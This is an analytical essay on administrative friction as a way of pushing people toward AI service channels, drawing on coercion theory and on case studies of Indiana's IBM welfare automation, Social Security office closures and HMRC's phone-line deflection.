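# Friction as a means of pushing people into AI systems, and how to measure it

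## What friction is and when it amounts to coercion

Friction is the time, steps, uncertainty and failed attempts, rather than the money, that stand between a person and what they want. It matters more now that many organisations offer the same service both through people, such as clerks or call-centre agents, and through AI, such as chatbots or other automated systems. Suppose a woman rings a benefits office about a missing payment. In a recorded message, she hears that the digital assistant can help at once and that the wait for an adviser is fifty minutes. Both options are free, and neither carries a penalty. If she uses the assistant, did she choose it or did the office push her into it, and how could anyone outside the office tell?

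The answer depends on things she cannot learn from the call: why the wait is fifty minutes, how long it was last year, whether the bot can trace a missing payment, and what the office is obliged to provide her.

### Burdens, sludge and ordeals

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burden of dealing with the state into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. Compliance costs are the work of following the rules, including forms, documents, renewals and answers to officials' demands. Psychological costs are the stigma, the stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. The caller faces all three. She has to find the number, work out which menu option leads to a person, wait, and then prove who she is, without knowing whether the call will be cut off.

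Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan based a 2018 book on the scheme, and *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) defines burdens as the "frictions" people face in their encounters with public services. In a set of lecture slides, Moynihan limits the concept to the rules of public services, excluding private providers. But the three costs don't depend on the state, and they apply just as well to a customer trying to cancel a subscription.

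Small burdens can have large effects. Moynihan and colleagues put take-up at close to 100 per cent for Social Security and Medicare, which cover nearly all older Americans, but at about two-thirds for food stamps and between 42 and 52 per cent for the cash welfare programme TANF. They attribute the difference mainly to the checks that programmes for the poor need to establish who is eligible. The comparison is loose, since the programmes also differ in what they pay. There is stronger evidence from the reminders that the US tax authority sends to people who seem to qualify for a tax credit for low earners but have not claimed it. The reminders change neither the rules nor the amount of the credit, yet they raised take-up in that group by 41 per cent. In a field experiment, simpler letters worked better than complicated ones.

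Behavioural economics offers an explanation for why a step that looks trivial to the administrator who designed it can put off many people. People weigh the present more heavily than the future, so they will avoid an unpleasant hour today even if it means a large loss later. They also tend to stick with what they already have.

"Burden" is a neutral term here. Moynihan and colleagues distinguish burdens from red tape, which specialists define as rules without a legitimate purpose, and they expect many burdens to have a good purpose. For example, a pension office that asks for proof of identity protects pensioners from theft. Friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want and does them no good in return is called sludge. The economist Richard Thaler popularized the word in 2018 as the counterpart of the nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without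 forbidding anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it for excessive or unjustified friction, and proposed finding and removing sludge through sludge audits, which are structured counts of the steps and time in a process.

That definition has a weakness, because a hassle can be useful overall even when it doesn't help the person who faces it. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an agency might deliberately make a benefit tiresome to claim, a device economists call an ordeal. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to someone in serious need and 30 to someone who is getting by, and that claiming it takes an afternoon in a queue, which each of them values at 40. The person in need gains 60 by queuing, so they join the queue. The other would lose 10, so they stay at home. The afternoon is wasted, since nobody receives the 40, but the agency has kept its money for those who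 need it most without checking anyone's finances.

The argument depends on an assumption about who finds the queue costly. If the person in need is ill, or loses pay for every hour away from work, the afternoon may cost her 110, while it may cost the other person, who has time to spare, only 20. The queue then turns away the person in need. On food stamps, *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as finding that enrolment barriers often weigh more on poorer and less healthy people. The habit of overweighting the present also weakens the argument, because it may lead someone who badly needs the benefit to give up in the queue.

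The same defence applies to a fifty-minute phone queue, because people with easy questions use the bot and leave the advisers more time for hard cases. This works if the people with hard cases are also the ones who can wait that long, which is far from obvious.

### Friction beside price

If the office charged ten dollars to speak to an adviser, the charge would be easier to scrutinize than a wait. It would appear on a bill, so callers could compare it with last year's, a newspaper could print it, and a legislature could vote on it. The office would also have to account for the revenue. A wait brings in no revenue, but it lets the office pay for fewer adviser hours. Callers make up the difference with their own time, which appears in nobody's budget.

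A wait also burdens some people more than others, unlike a price, which is the same number for everyone. Someone who misses work paid at 24 dollars an hour loses 20 dollars in a fifty-minute wait. A salaried worker who leaves the phone on speaker and answers email loses almost nothing, while a person on prepaid credit may run out of it before an adviser picks up. People bear these losses in private, and the wait leaves no record unless someone logs it.

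Governments record some of this friction. ResponsiveGov's *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2025) credits the US Department of Homeland Security with removing 21 million "burden hours" from its dealings with the public. Such totals are useful for comparing one year with the next, but they cannot show who spent the hours or who gave up halfway.

Moynihan and colleagues describe these hard-to-see burdens as a form of "hidden politics". Their example is Wisconsin's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, where the level of burden changed with the philosophy of each of three governors. Officials can present a change of procedure as a technical fix and avoid the public argument that a cut in benefits would face. Few voters or even legislators will notice how the change affects the number of people who get through.

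The effort gap is how much more time, and how many more steps and failures, the human route involves than the AI route. For the woman on the phone the gap looks like fifty minutes, but failures on either route can change it. If the line drops half of all callers just as they reach the front, and they ring again, one conversation with an adviser takes two attempts and a hundred minutes on average. If a five-minute session with the bot settles four cases in ten, and the other six callers then join a fifty-minute queue that drops nobody, starting with the bot takes 5 + 0.6 × 50 = 35 minutes on average. Four of those ten callers finish in five minutes, but the other six take fifty-five because the bot only added a step before they reached a person.

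The gap in friction between the two routes is therefore better reported as several numbers (minutes, steps and failure rates, each by type of case) than as one. Predicting how many people a given gap will move from one route to the other requires a statistical model of choice. Even a good prediction would not show whether the office had coerced anyone.

### Two tests of coercion

Philosophers writing about coercion have mostly used examples such as robbers and slave owners rather than everyday friction such as phone queues. Modern discussion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists his conditions in simplified form. The coercer aims to keep someone from doing something. He credibly tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive. She refrains, partly to avoid that consequence.

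The recorded message comes surprisingly close to coercion. The office has told the caller, credibly, that reaching a person will take fifty minutes, and she uses the bot for that reason. It is unclear whether the office wants her off the phone or just has too few advisers. It is also unclear whether the message amounts to a threat. A threat, unlike an offer, is a proposal to make someone worse off, so the answer depends on what her situation is compared with.

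Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events, which he saw could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these the statistical baseline and the moral baseline. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating. When the two baselines give different results, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer.

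The choice of baseline matters in practice because phone service gets worse slowly. If callers have had fifty-minute waits for five years, an instant bot improves on what they are used to. But if the office ought to answer within ten minutes, they are still worse off than they should be, no matter how long the service has been bad.

Being worse off than last year is not enough to show coercion either. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off, but he has not threatened them; he is making a poorer offer. The difference between a poorer offer and coercion is a prior right, which Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, illustrates with two cases from Alan Wertheimer. A private pharmacist sells urgently needed medicine for a reasonable 50 dollars. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense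 it free, demands a 50-dollar kickback. The patient faces the same choice in both cases and pays, but only the corrupt pharmacist coerces him, because only in that case did he have a right to free medicine. The cases fit phone queues quite well if the patient's 50 dollars become a caller's 50 minutes. A software company that never promised telephone support resembles the private pharmacist. A public office that has a duty to answer, but lets the queue grow to move people to its bot, is closer to the corrupt one.

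To count as coercion under Wertheimer's test, a proposal must threaten to leave the person worse off than she ought to be, and it must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition keeps trivial wrongs from counting as coercion. The other family of tests also looks at what alternatives the person has left.

Joseph Raz is the usual reference here. *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) sets out his view that people can be part authors of their own lives only if they have the necessary mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz describes a man in a pit who has only trivial choices and a hounded woman who can think of nothing except staying alive. Neither is autonomous. A claimant whose rent depends on today's call is partly in the hounded woman's position, and a menu that offers only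 the bot, by text, voice or app, slightly resembles the pit. These comparisons are limited because Raz is writing about whole lives, and one bad phone call rarely ruins a life. He also treats coercion and a shortage of options as separate failings.

In Serena Olsaretti's version, which fits a single decision, someone acts non-voluntarily if she does something because she has no acceptable alternative. Kiener notes that Olsaretti judges acceptability by an objective list of needs. That helps an outside observer, who can more easily find out whether a wait would make someone miss a shift or a meal than how desperate she felt.

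A wider effort gap can meet both tests, either one, or neither:

- A retailer cuts its phone staff, the wait goes from ten minutes to fifty, and its bot handles refunds at once. It never promised ten minutes, and customers can walk into a shop. This is worse service and nothing more.
- A tax office lets its wait grow in the same way although the law obliges it to answer within ten minutes. Its counter across the road has no queue. Callers get less than the office owes them, but they have a decent way round.
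- A food charity with one volunteer on the phone adds a bot. It has taken nothing away and owes nobody a particular service. A mother who needs a parcel tonight and cannot get through uses the bot because nothing else will do.
- A benefits office with a legal duty to take claims by phone thins out its phone staff to shift claimants to the bot. A man on hourly wages, with rent due, has no other workable way to claim.

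Only the benefits office meets Wertheimer's criteria for coercion. The mother has good reason to complain about her situation, but little reason to complain about the charity. Garnett would add that coercion can be bad for a person because she lives under someone else's will, even if nobody has violated her rights. That is a reason to record cases like the mother's as well as those where someone is at fault.

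Most theorists agree with Nozick that coercion has to succeed. On that view, a caller who waits the full fifty minutes has not been coerced, and neither has one who hangs up and gives up the payment. Both may have lost more than the people who switched to the bot, but an auditor who counted only the switchers would miss them.

Wertheimer also surveyed how courts use the idea of coercion, from contracts to plea bargains, and concluded that whether a coercion claim is true mostly depends on a prior moral inquiry. Measuring minutes and steps can therefore show how large a gap is and whom it affects, but not what the office owed them.

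### Improving the AI route and degrading the human one

The effort gap can grow simply because the AI gets better. If the time a bot takes falls from twenty minutes to two while the wait for a person stays at fifty, the gap widens from thirty minutes to forty-eight. Callers who want a person still have the same option as before, and those willing to use the bot save eighteen minutes. A regulator who treated the wider gap as evidence of pressure would be penalising an improvement.

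An AI route might improve more than speed. Jo and colleagues interviewed ten people who had applied for food stamps and been rejected at least once. They showed the participants a sample rejection letter and let them question a chatbot built on the programme's policy manual and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Several of the burdens participants described came from the human route. Some caseworkers had encouraged them, but hostile ones had made them feel like criminals. They expected to feel less watched and freer to ask questions with a machine. The interviews also revealed new burdens, many of them related to trust, and Jo and colleagues warn that some of the expected relief may come from trusting the system more than it deserves. The study is small, and its participants were comfortable with technology. They were recruited from a Reddit forum, and nine of the ten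 had a bachelor's or professional degree. None of them used the chatbot to make an actual claim. The study is evidence of what applicants hope for, and a fair reason not to assume that the human route is kinder.

There is one philosophical reason to think an extra option might hurt. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that some enticing options, which people tend to take up once they are available, lead people away from what they would have wanted on reflection. A bot that gives fluent but wrong answers within seconds at eleven at night could be such an option for a claimant whose case needed an adviser. But this objection is to the bot's failures, so it doesn't apply to a fast bot that answers correctly.

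The objection does show that the size of the gap is the wrong test, so we should look at which route changed. An operator improves the AI route when it makes that route quicker, simpler or more reliable and leaves the human route as it was. It degrades the human route when it makes a person slower to reach, harder to find or less likely to help. Two offices may both report a gap of forty-eight minutes today. At one, the wait for a person has been fifty minutes for years and the bot has become quick. At the other, the wait for a person was ten minutes until the bot arrived and has risen since. Distinguishing the two cases requires dated measurements of each route over time, because the gap today is the same at both offices.

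David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers explains why degradation is the more serious charge. An employer offers a destitute man on an island a job at very low pay, which is better than starving. If the employer has also been stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman says the job should be compared with the life the man could have had without that interference, which makes the offer coercive. An operator that degrades its phone line and then presents its bot as the convenient choice is in much the same position. The bot is the better option because the operator made the phone line worse.

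Some cases are hard to classify. An office may fund its bot by not replacing advisers who retire, which improves the automated route and degrades the human one. Another may keep every adviser while the number of calls doubles. The wait grows, and whether that counts as degradation depends on whether the office had a duty to keep up with demand. A successful bot can also change the wait for a person. If it handles the easy calls, the remaining callers, who have the hardest problems, might reach an adviser sooner. But if the office cuts staff to match, they might wait as long as before.

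Sometimes there is pressure to use AI but no operator applying it. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used large language models, often while complaining that the tools harmed their writing and thinking. Viana and colleagues call this adoption a "coercive condition", since students can refuse the tools in principle but fall behind if they do. They fall behind because their colleagues have become faster, not because anyone has slowed the old way of working. Kiener notes that almost all theorists require a person or a group to do the coercing, and it is hard to name one here. It is easier in the case of the benefits office, which staffs the phone line, runs the bot and holds the logs for both, so an auditor can ask the office when and why the wait for a person went up.

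## Indiana's automated welfare offices

In October 2007 Indiana began replacing the local caseworkers who handled its welfare claims with remote call centres, a website and a central document-scanning operation. IBM ran the new system. The state halted the rollout after it had reached 59 of 92 counties, and the other 33 kept their caseworkers. Because the rollout dates were known and some counties never switched, economists could later estimate how many people lost benefits as a result.

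This was an older kind of automation than today's chatbots. Software stored the documents and sorted the work into queues, but people still answered the phones, and the state made the final decision on who qualified. The change was also more drastic than making claimants wait longer for a person, because the automated counties no longer had personal caseworkers, so claimants could not choose between a human route and an automated one.

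### From a caseworker to a queue

Indiana automated its welfare offices partly to reduce friction. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the state's system "America's worst welfare system", and the Court of Appeals of Indiana noted in *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014) that analysts had found the neediest citizens making more than two million unnecessary trips a year. Officials also wanted to save money and stop fraud, which they worried that personal ties between caseworkers and claimants invited. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) mentions a caseworker who had colluded with church members to take $62,000. Yet the state's error rates for food stamps were only slightly above the national average, and lower than those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, and about 1,500 of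 the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the company's call centres.

The paperwork was heavy under both systems. People applying for food stamps, TANF or Medicaid had to list everyone in the household and every source of income, document both, and usually complete an interview. They had to repeat much of this at each renewal (recertification). Before the change, a caseworker with a fixed list of families guided each claimant through the process face to face, and the local office held the family's papers.

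Under the new system, a claimant went through these steps:

1. She applied online or by phone. Software put each task into a common queue, so she spoke to a different operator every time she called.
2. She sent in her documents. If the local office had them only on paper, she had to send them again, because IBM wanted every record in electronic form.
3. She waited for a telephone interview at a time the agency had set.
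4. If she missed the interview or the agency could not find a document, she got a letter refusing or ending the benefit for "failure to cooperate". The letter did not say what was missing.
5. She could then appeal or apply again, and either could take months.

Many claimants who did everything right still failed to get through one of these steps. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. Wu and Meyer, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, report a backlog of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009. Call-centre workers fell so far behind that they sometimes recommended refusing an application early to make their processing look more timely.

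The state's later complaint against IBM describes a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid and then her food stamps. The complaint also describes a deaf claimant whose benefits came much later because she could not do the telephone interview that IBM required. The state had an interest in choosing the worst examples, but research on food stamps elsewhere suggests that interview scheduling matters even without such failures. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that a later interview date, which left recipients less time to reschedule if they missed the interview, cut the rate of successful renewals by 22 per cent. If everyone who failed to renew had been ineligible, the date would have made no difference. Most of those who lost their food stamps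 were soon back on the programme, but a quarter stayed off it for more than a year.

The ACLU of Indiana, a civil liberties group, sued over the letters in 2008 on behalf of Sheila Perdue, who had lost her benefits after handing in what she thought were all the papers. The agency had also scheduled her for a phone interview although it knew she had a hearing impairment, according to The Indiana Lawyer, in *Social-services recipients entitled to injunctive relief*. The national ACLU said the agency could demand 20 to 30 documents, and one missing item was enough for a rejection. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, the agency replied that it contacted people several times before refusing them, and that each letter carried a code for the type of problem. A code could indicate a failure to verify income, for example, but did not identify the missing payslip.

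According to Justia's summary of *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), Indiana's Supreme Court held that the letters explained too little to satisfy due process, but that the agency could refuse food stamps to people who failed to cooperate. Perdue had a right to reasonable accommodation of her disabilities, though not necessarily to a caseworker. The ruling matters under Wertheimer's test of coercion, which compares people's situation with what they have a right to. Claimants had a right to a process they could follow, but the court did not give them a right to deal with a person.

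### How the contract ended

Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009 and asked IBM for a plan to fix the system in the counties that already used it. That December, the state ended the ten-year contract less than three years in. It then moved to a "hybrid" system in which local offices again decided who was eligible and claimants had more chances to meet a caseworker.

The state and IBM then sued each other for breach of contract. IBM argued that the state's design had been doomed from the start, although IBM had agreed to build it. It also blamed the economic downturn and the 2008 floods, as Inside INdiana Business reported in *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*. The state's lawyers called IBM's work flawed from the beginning, which conflicted with what officials had said at the time. The Indianapolis Business Journal found that the head of the agency had publicly promised "great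 care" eight days before the system expanded to 27 more counties. The lawyers said officials had praised IBM to help the project succeed.

The trial judge ruled for IBM in 2012, though he said that "neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012). The Court of Appeals of Indiana reversed him in 2014, finding that IBM had failed at the most basic part of the job, getting services to poor people on time. The state's Supreme Court agreed in 2016 that IBM's breaches, taken together, were material (Justia's summary of *State v. Int'l Bus. Machines Corp*). A judge then set the damages at $128 million, less about $50 million that the state owed IBM (Louisville Public Media, 2017). In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld $125 million in direct damages (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019).

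### Measuring the losses

The courts had to decide whether IBM had kept its contract, not how many people lost benefits because of the new system. The second question is harder, partly because the recession was increasing the number of people on welfare at the same time. Suppose a county that kept its caseworkers went from 1,000 food-stamp recipients to 1,200, while a similar county under IBM went from 1,000 to 1,020. The IBM county gained recipients, but it had 15 per cent fewer than if it had grown at the same rate as the first.

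Wu and Meyer made this comparison across the state, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. They used administrative records of nearly three million recipients, linked to tax data. IBM's system arrived in three waves: 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. In simplified form, their equation for each county and month is:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls + error

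The county effect absorbs lasting differences between counties, such as one being poorer than another, and the month effect absorbs anything that affected the whole state at once. "Automated" is 0 until IBM's system reaches the county and 1 afterwards, so β is the change that came with the system. A β of −0.10 means roughly 10 per cent fewer recipients. Wu and Meyer also estimated the gap separately for each quarter before and after the switch, to see when it appeared.

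| Programme | How often recipients renewed | Fall after one year | Average fall over three years | Gap four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash aid) | Every 6 months, and they reported every change in income | 24% | 19.0% | None |
| Food stamps | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 10.1% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 2.8% | 2% |

The estimates assume that outcomes in the automated and unautomated counties would have moved in parallel without IBM's automation. This assumption needs some defending because the automated counties were poorer and more rural. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which contain Indianapolis and part of greater Chicago and have no good match among the automated ones. Among the remaining counties, food-stamp enrolment in the two groups had followed the same path for 18 years before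 the rollout. The results were also much the same when the automated counties were compared with border counties in neighbouring states instead of Indiana's unautomated counties.

A staggered rollout can also bias the estimate, because the standard regression can compare counties that switched later with counties that had already switched. If the early counties are still losing people, the later counties' losses look too small. This had little effect in Indiana, because all three waves fell within seven months and at least 82 per cent of the estimate came from comparisons with counties that never switched. Newer methods that avoid the problem gave similar estimates.

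The Medicaid figure is the weakest of the three. It was no longer statistically significant when Wu and Meyer allowed for possible local shocks shared by neighbouring counties in the same wave. They also looked at programmes that IBM did not handle, where there should have been no effect. Social Security and Medicare enrolment barely moved, but Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which pays poor people who are disabled or elderly, fell by 2 to 3 per cent. Perhaps caseworkers used to tell their clients about SSI. But if the drop reflects some other difference between the counties, that difference could also account for much of the Medicaid result, though not for the other two losses, of 15 and 24 per cent.

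Neither of IBM's excuses, the recession and the floods, explains why enrolment fell behind where IBM took over. In the same data, unemployment followed similar trends in both groups of counties, and leaving out the 26 counties that the floods hit hardest barely changed the results. A rush of new claims may still have made the call centres worse than they would have been in a normal year.

The enrolment figures do not distinguish people who gave up from people whom the system cut off by mistake. Both groups lost their benefits, but only the first was responding to the effort involved. The falls in Indiana's enrolment therefore measure the effect of a badly run system, and give only an upper limit on how many people its hassles discouraged.

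### Why renewal mattered so much

TANF, food stamps and Medicaid all used the same call centres, but TANF lost six times as large a share of its recipients as Medicaid. The monthly rate of joining fell by a similar amount for all three after the switch, between 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points. The programmes differed much more in how many existing recipients left. The share leaving each month rose by 1.05 percentage points for TANF and 0.74 for food stamps, but by only 0.04 for Medicaid, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

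Frequent renewals give a faulty system more chances to drop someone. If one renewal in ten goes wrong, a programme with a yearly renewal loses 10 per cent of its recipients in a year, and one with two renewals loses 19 per cent. The actual gap between TANF and Medicaid was much wider. TANF recipients also had to report every change in income, and their incomes changed often because many of them had to work or look for work. Medicaid patients could sometimes get help with the forms from hospitals and doctors, who had a financial interest in keeping them insured.

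Wu and Meyer followed people who were receiving TANF, food stamps and Medicaid just before the rollout. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 per cent for TANF, 4.2 per cent for food stamps and almost nothing for Medicaid. The programmes' requirements, and the help available in meeting them, explain most of this gap. TANF recipients were worse off on average and may have coped less well with the call centres, but that cannot explain a gap among people who received all three benefits.

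### Who dropped out

According to the ordeal argument, hassle mostly deters the people who need a benefit least. In Indiana, this was roughly true of new applicants but false of existing recipients.

In the automated counties, new food-stamp recipients' incomes over the three years to 2007 were 8.9 per cent lower than those of new recipients would have been without the switch. New recipients were also more likely to have a disabled person in the household. This suggests that fewer better-off people were joining. But the people leaving food stamps were also poorer, by 7.9 per cent, and more often disabled, and they had been receiving benefits for longer. Those still on food stamps were only 2.8 per cent poorer as a group, so a poorer caseload doesn't fully explain the pattern among leavers.

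Wu and Meyer argue that hassle drives away both the least needy and the neediest people. Someone who barely qualifies may decide not to bother with the form. Someone in serious difficulty will apply anyway, stay on the programme for years, and have to renew repeatedly until a renewal goes wrong. The remaining recipients were slightly needier on average than before, so an auditor who looked only at that average would have concluded that the system had improved targeting, and would have missed the people in greatest need who had lost their benefits.

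Some of the losses may have been intended. The share of food-stamp cases receiving too much money fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which suggests that some of the people who stayed away were ineligible. This comparison is weaker than the other evidence because it covers the whole state, including the counties IBM never reached.

### When Social Security offices closed

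A second study, *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019), comes closer to isolating the effect of effort. It examines 118 local offices that the US Social Security Administration had closed since 2000. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits, but state officials decide who is disabled enough to receive them. A closure therefore made it harder to apply without changing the benefit, the medical standard or the officials who judged claims.

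Deshpande and Li compared each area that lost an office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Comparing it with areas that kept their offices could have misled, because the agency did not choose which offices to close at random. Local conditions helped to predict which offices closed but did not consistently predict when. Applications in the two groups moved in parallel until the closure. Afterwards, in the areas that had lost an office, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 per cent, and neither had recovered two years later.

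Awards fell by a larger percentage than applications, so the remaining applications were less likely to succeed than before. Deshpande and Li express this as a ratio, (1 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.100) = 0.94. A ratio below 1 means that the closures screened out strong claims more than weak ones. In a typical area and quarter, there were 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards. If the closure did not change the chances of those who still applied, about four in five of the missing applicants would have received benefits. That estimate may be slightly too high, because some people who applied without help from an office may have presented their case less well.

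Applications fell by 3 per cent among the most severely disabled people and by 5 per cent among those whom officials would reject. The largest fall, 34 per cent, was among people with moderately severe conditions, whom officials typically refuse at first and accept on appeal. Applications fell by 14 per cent among people who had not finished high school, compared with 5 per cent among college graduates.

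Whether this is a bad result depends partly on who ought to receive the benefit. By the government's own standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved. If only the most severely disabled deserved benefits, the savings would have exceeded the costs.

The added friction looks small in the agency's figures. On average, the wait at the nearest remaining office rose by 4.8 minutes, the drive to it by ten minutes, and the time to process an application by 3.4 days. Deshpande and Li attribute 54 per cent of the lost applications to congestion at the remaining offices, 4 per cent to distance, and 42 per cent to other difficulties of switching offices, such as finding out where to go. Each extra day of processing was associated with a fall in applications of 1.8 percentage points, but this includes the effects of other kinds of congestion, such as rushed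 or poorer help, for which they use processing time as a stand-in.

They also calculated that people behaved as if an hour of their time were worth about $100, several times what most of them could earn. For SSDI, the insurance programme for people with a work history, they valued an application at $20,800, which is two years of benefits multiplied by a two-thirds chance of success. Applications fell by 7 per cent, and they assumed that a closure added 15 hours to applying, so the value of an hour is 0.07 × 20,800 / 15, or $97. The 15 hours are a guess. Using 30 hours would give $49, and using five would give $291. Even $49 is high for people on small incomes, which fits the idea that potential applicants overweight an immediate hassle or never learn what they could claim.

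Most of the people who disappeared from the figures in either study did not switch to an automated route. In Indiana there was no other route to switch from, and people who lost a benefit were not getting it through a machine instead. The Social Security closures provide limited evidence of switching, because people could apply for SSDI online throughout the period, but could not apply for SSI online until 2017. After a closure, online applications rose by about 14 per cent, from fewer than three per area per quarter. That is about 0.4 extra applications, against a net loss of 3.3, so roughly eight or nine people gave up for each one who moved to the website. An agency that tracked only online applications would have recorded the increase and missed the larger loss. In their online appendix, Deshpande and Li report a clear rise in online filing among high-school graduates but none among people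 who had not finished high school, the group whose applications had fallen most.

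## The British tax authority's phone lines

British law requires taxpayers to deal with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), and they still owe tax if they give up trying to reach it. HMRC also pays some benefits, so people who give up on claiming them lose money. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, found that callers spent seven million hours waiting for HMRC's advisers in 2022-23, more than twice as long as three years earlier.

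In its January 2025 report *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts*, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, accused HMRC of being "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in the hope that callers would go online instead (quoted in Civil Service World).

In 2023-24, HMRC answered 66.4 per cent of attempts to reach an adviser, against a target of 85 per cent, and the average wait was more than 23 minutes, according to the committee's figures in the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration* (2025). In the first 11 months of that year, HMRC cut off 43,690 people who had been on hold for 70 minutes, up from 6,875 in the whole previous year. The BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service* reported that HMRC neither warned them nor rang them back. A year earlier, the committee had already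 blamed an "all-time low" in service on "conscious choices made by HMRC and HM Treasury", according to Tax Journal.

### Moving callers online

HMRC has openly tried to move callers online since at least 2012, a practice organisations call channel shift. In 2021 it agreed to save £75 million a year on customer service by 2024-25, and moving people to digital services was a key part of the plan. When inflation rose, the government asked for further savings. HMRC protected its tax compliance work and raised the customer service target to £149 million. It also aimed to cut phone and postal contacts by 30 per cent, from 180 million a year to 126 million.

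One of its tools was the deflection message, a recording that points callers to a website or app. At first, callers could ignore the message and hold for an adviser. Later HMRC also began ending some calls after the message if it believed the caller could solve the problem online. The National Audit Office counted what happened to the calls, scaling up 11 months of data for 2023-24:

| Calls, in millions | 2021-22 | 2022-23 | 2023-24 |
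|---|---|---|---|
| Ended after a deflection message | 8.3 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Ended with a busy message or cut-off | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Caller hung up in the queue | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Answered by an adviser | 20.8 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| Answered, as a share of all calls | 59% | 53% | 45% |
| Answered, by HMRC's own measure | 77.3% | 71.1% | 67.2% |

The 70-minute cut-offs made the headlines, but they affected only about one call in 770. Deflection messages ended one call in three.

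The last two rows differ because HMRC's measure counts only callers who hear the recorded messages and still choose to speak to an adviser. Suppose 100 people ring and advisers can answer 45. If the messages turn away 33, HMRC scores 45 out of 67, or 67 per cent. If they turn away 47, it scores 45 out of 53, or 85 per cent, and meets its target without answering any more calls. HMRC knew that restricting its phone service could have this effect, and it expected its reported performance to improve when it closed some helplines.

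HMRC did not know how many of the deflected callers solved their problem, because it could not track people from the phone to the website. Of the deflected callers, 28 per cent were satisfied, compared with 63 per cent of those who spoke to an adviser. Many deflected callers would have found the digital assistant, a chatbot that HMRC introduced in 2020. When the auditors gave it 53 routine tax queries, about half its answers would probably have left the customer needing an adviser. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Public Accounts Committee inquiry*, a submission on behalf of people who cannot afford a tax adviser, described similar tests. In most of them, the assistant did not automatically offer a webchat with a person, and its replies sent people back to the written guidance.

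HMRC has also moved people online by making the online route better. In 2023 it replaced a largely paper-based Child Benefit system with a digital one, and the time from application to payment in simple cases fell from about 20 days to three. Between June 2023 and March 2024, 79 per cent of claims were digital.

### The helpline closures

In 2023-24 HMRC closed or restricted four helplines. The largest served people in Self Assessment, the system for those who file their own tax returns. HMRC shut it for three months from June 2023, with two working days' notice, and moved its 350 staff to other work. From 11 December 2023 to the filing deadline on 31 January 2024, the line took only priority queries.

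HMRC evaluated the two trials and found no harm to the number of returns filed or the payment of tax. It also concluded that more people had used its online services. On 19 March 2024 it published these results and announced that the Self Assessment line would close from April to September every year and the VAT line would open only five days a month. HMRC withdrew the plan the next day after an outcry.

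The evaluation was weak evidence for closing the line permanently. Filing rates are a poor test of whether people got help, because people who face a penalty for filing late will usually file even if they are unsure their return is right. HMRC did not check whether the returns were accurate. Customers' satisfaction and their ratings of how easy HMRC was to deal with fell during both trials. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group added that tax charities had received many more calls while the line was shut, and that HMRC itself had written that it was "too early to say" whether people had moved online for good.

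Many people still seem to have wanted a person. During the summer closure, 68 per cent of people using the digital assistant asked for a live chat, according to the accountancy firm Dunkleys. About a third of the assistant's users did so in 2022-23. The two groups may have had different questions, so the closure may not explain the whole rise.

One closure did bring a clear benefit. After HMRC permanently shut its VAT registration helpline in May 2023, callers could no longer ask about a delay, but the time it took to register a business fell from 40 working days to 20.

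### Calls that cause more calls

A slow office creates some of its own work. Suppose an accountant writes to HMRC about a client's refund and hears nothing for a month. She rings to ask whether the letter arrived. The adviser who takes her call could have been answering letters, so the next accountant waits even longer for a reply and also rings.

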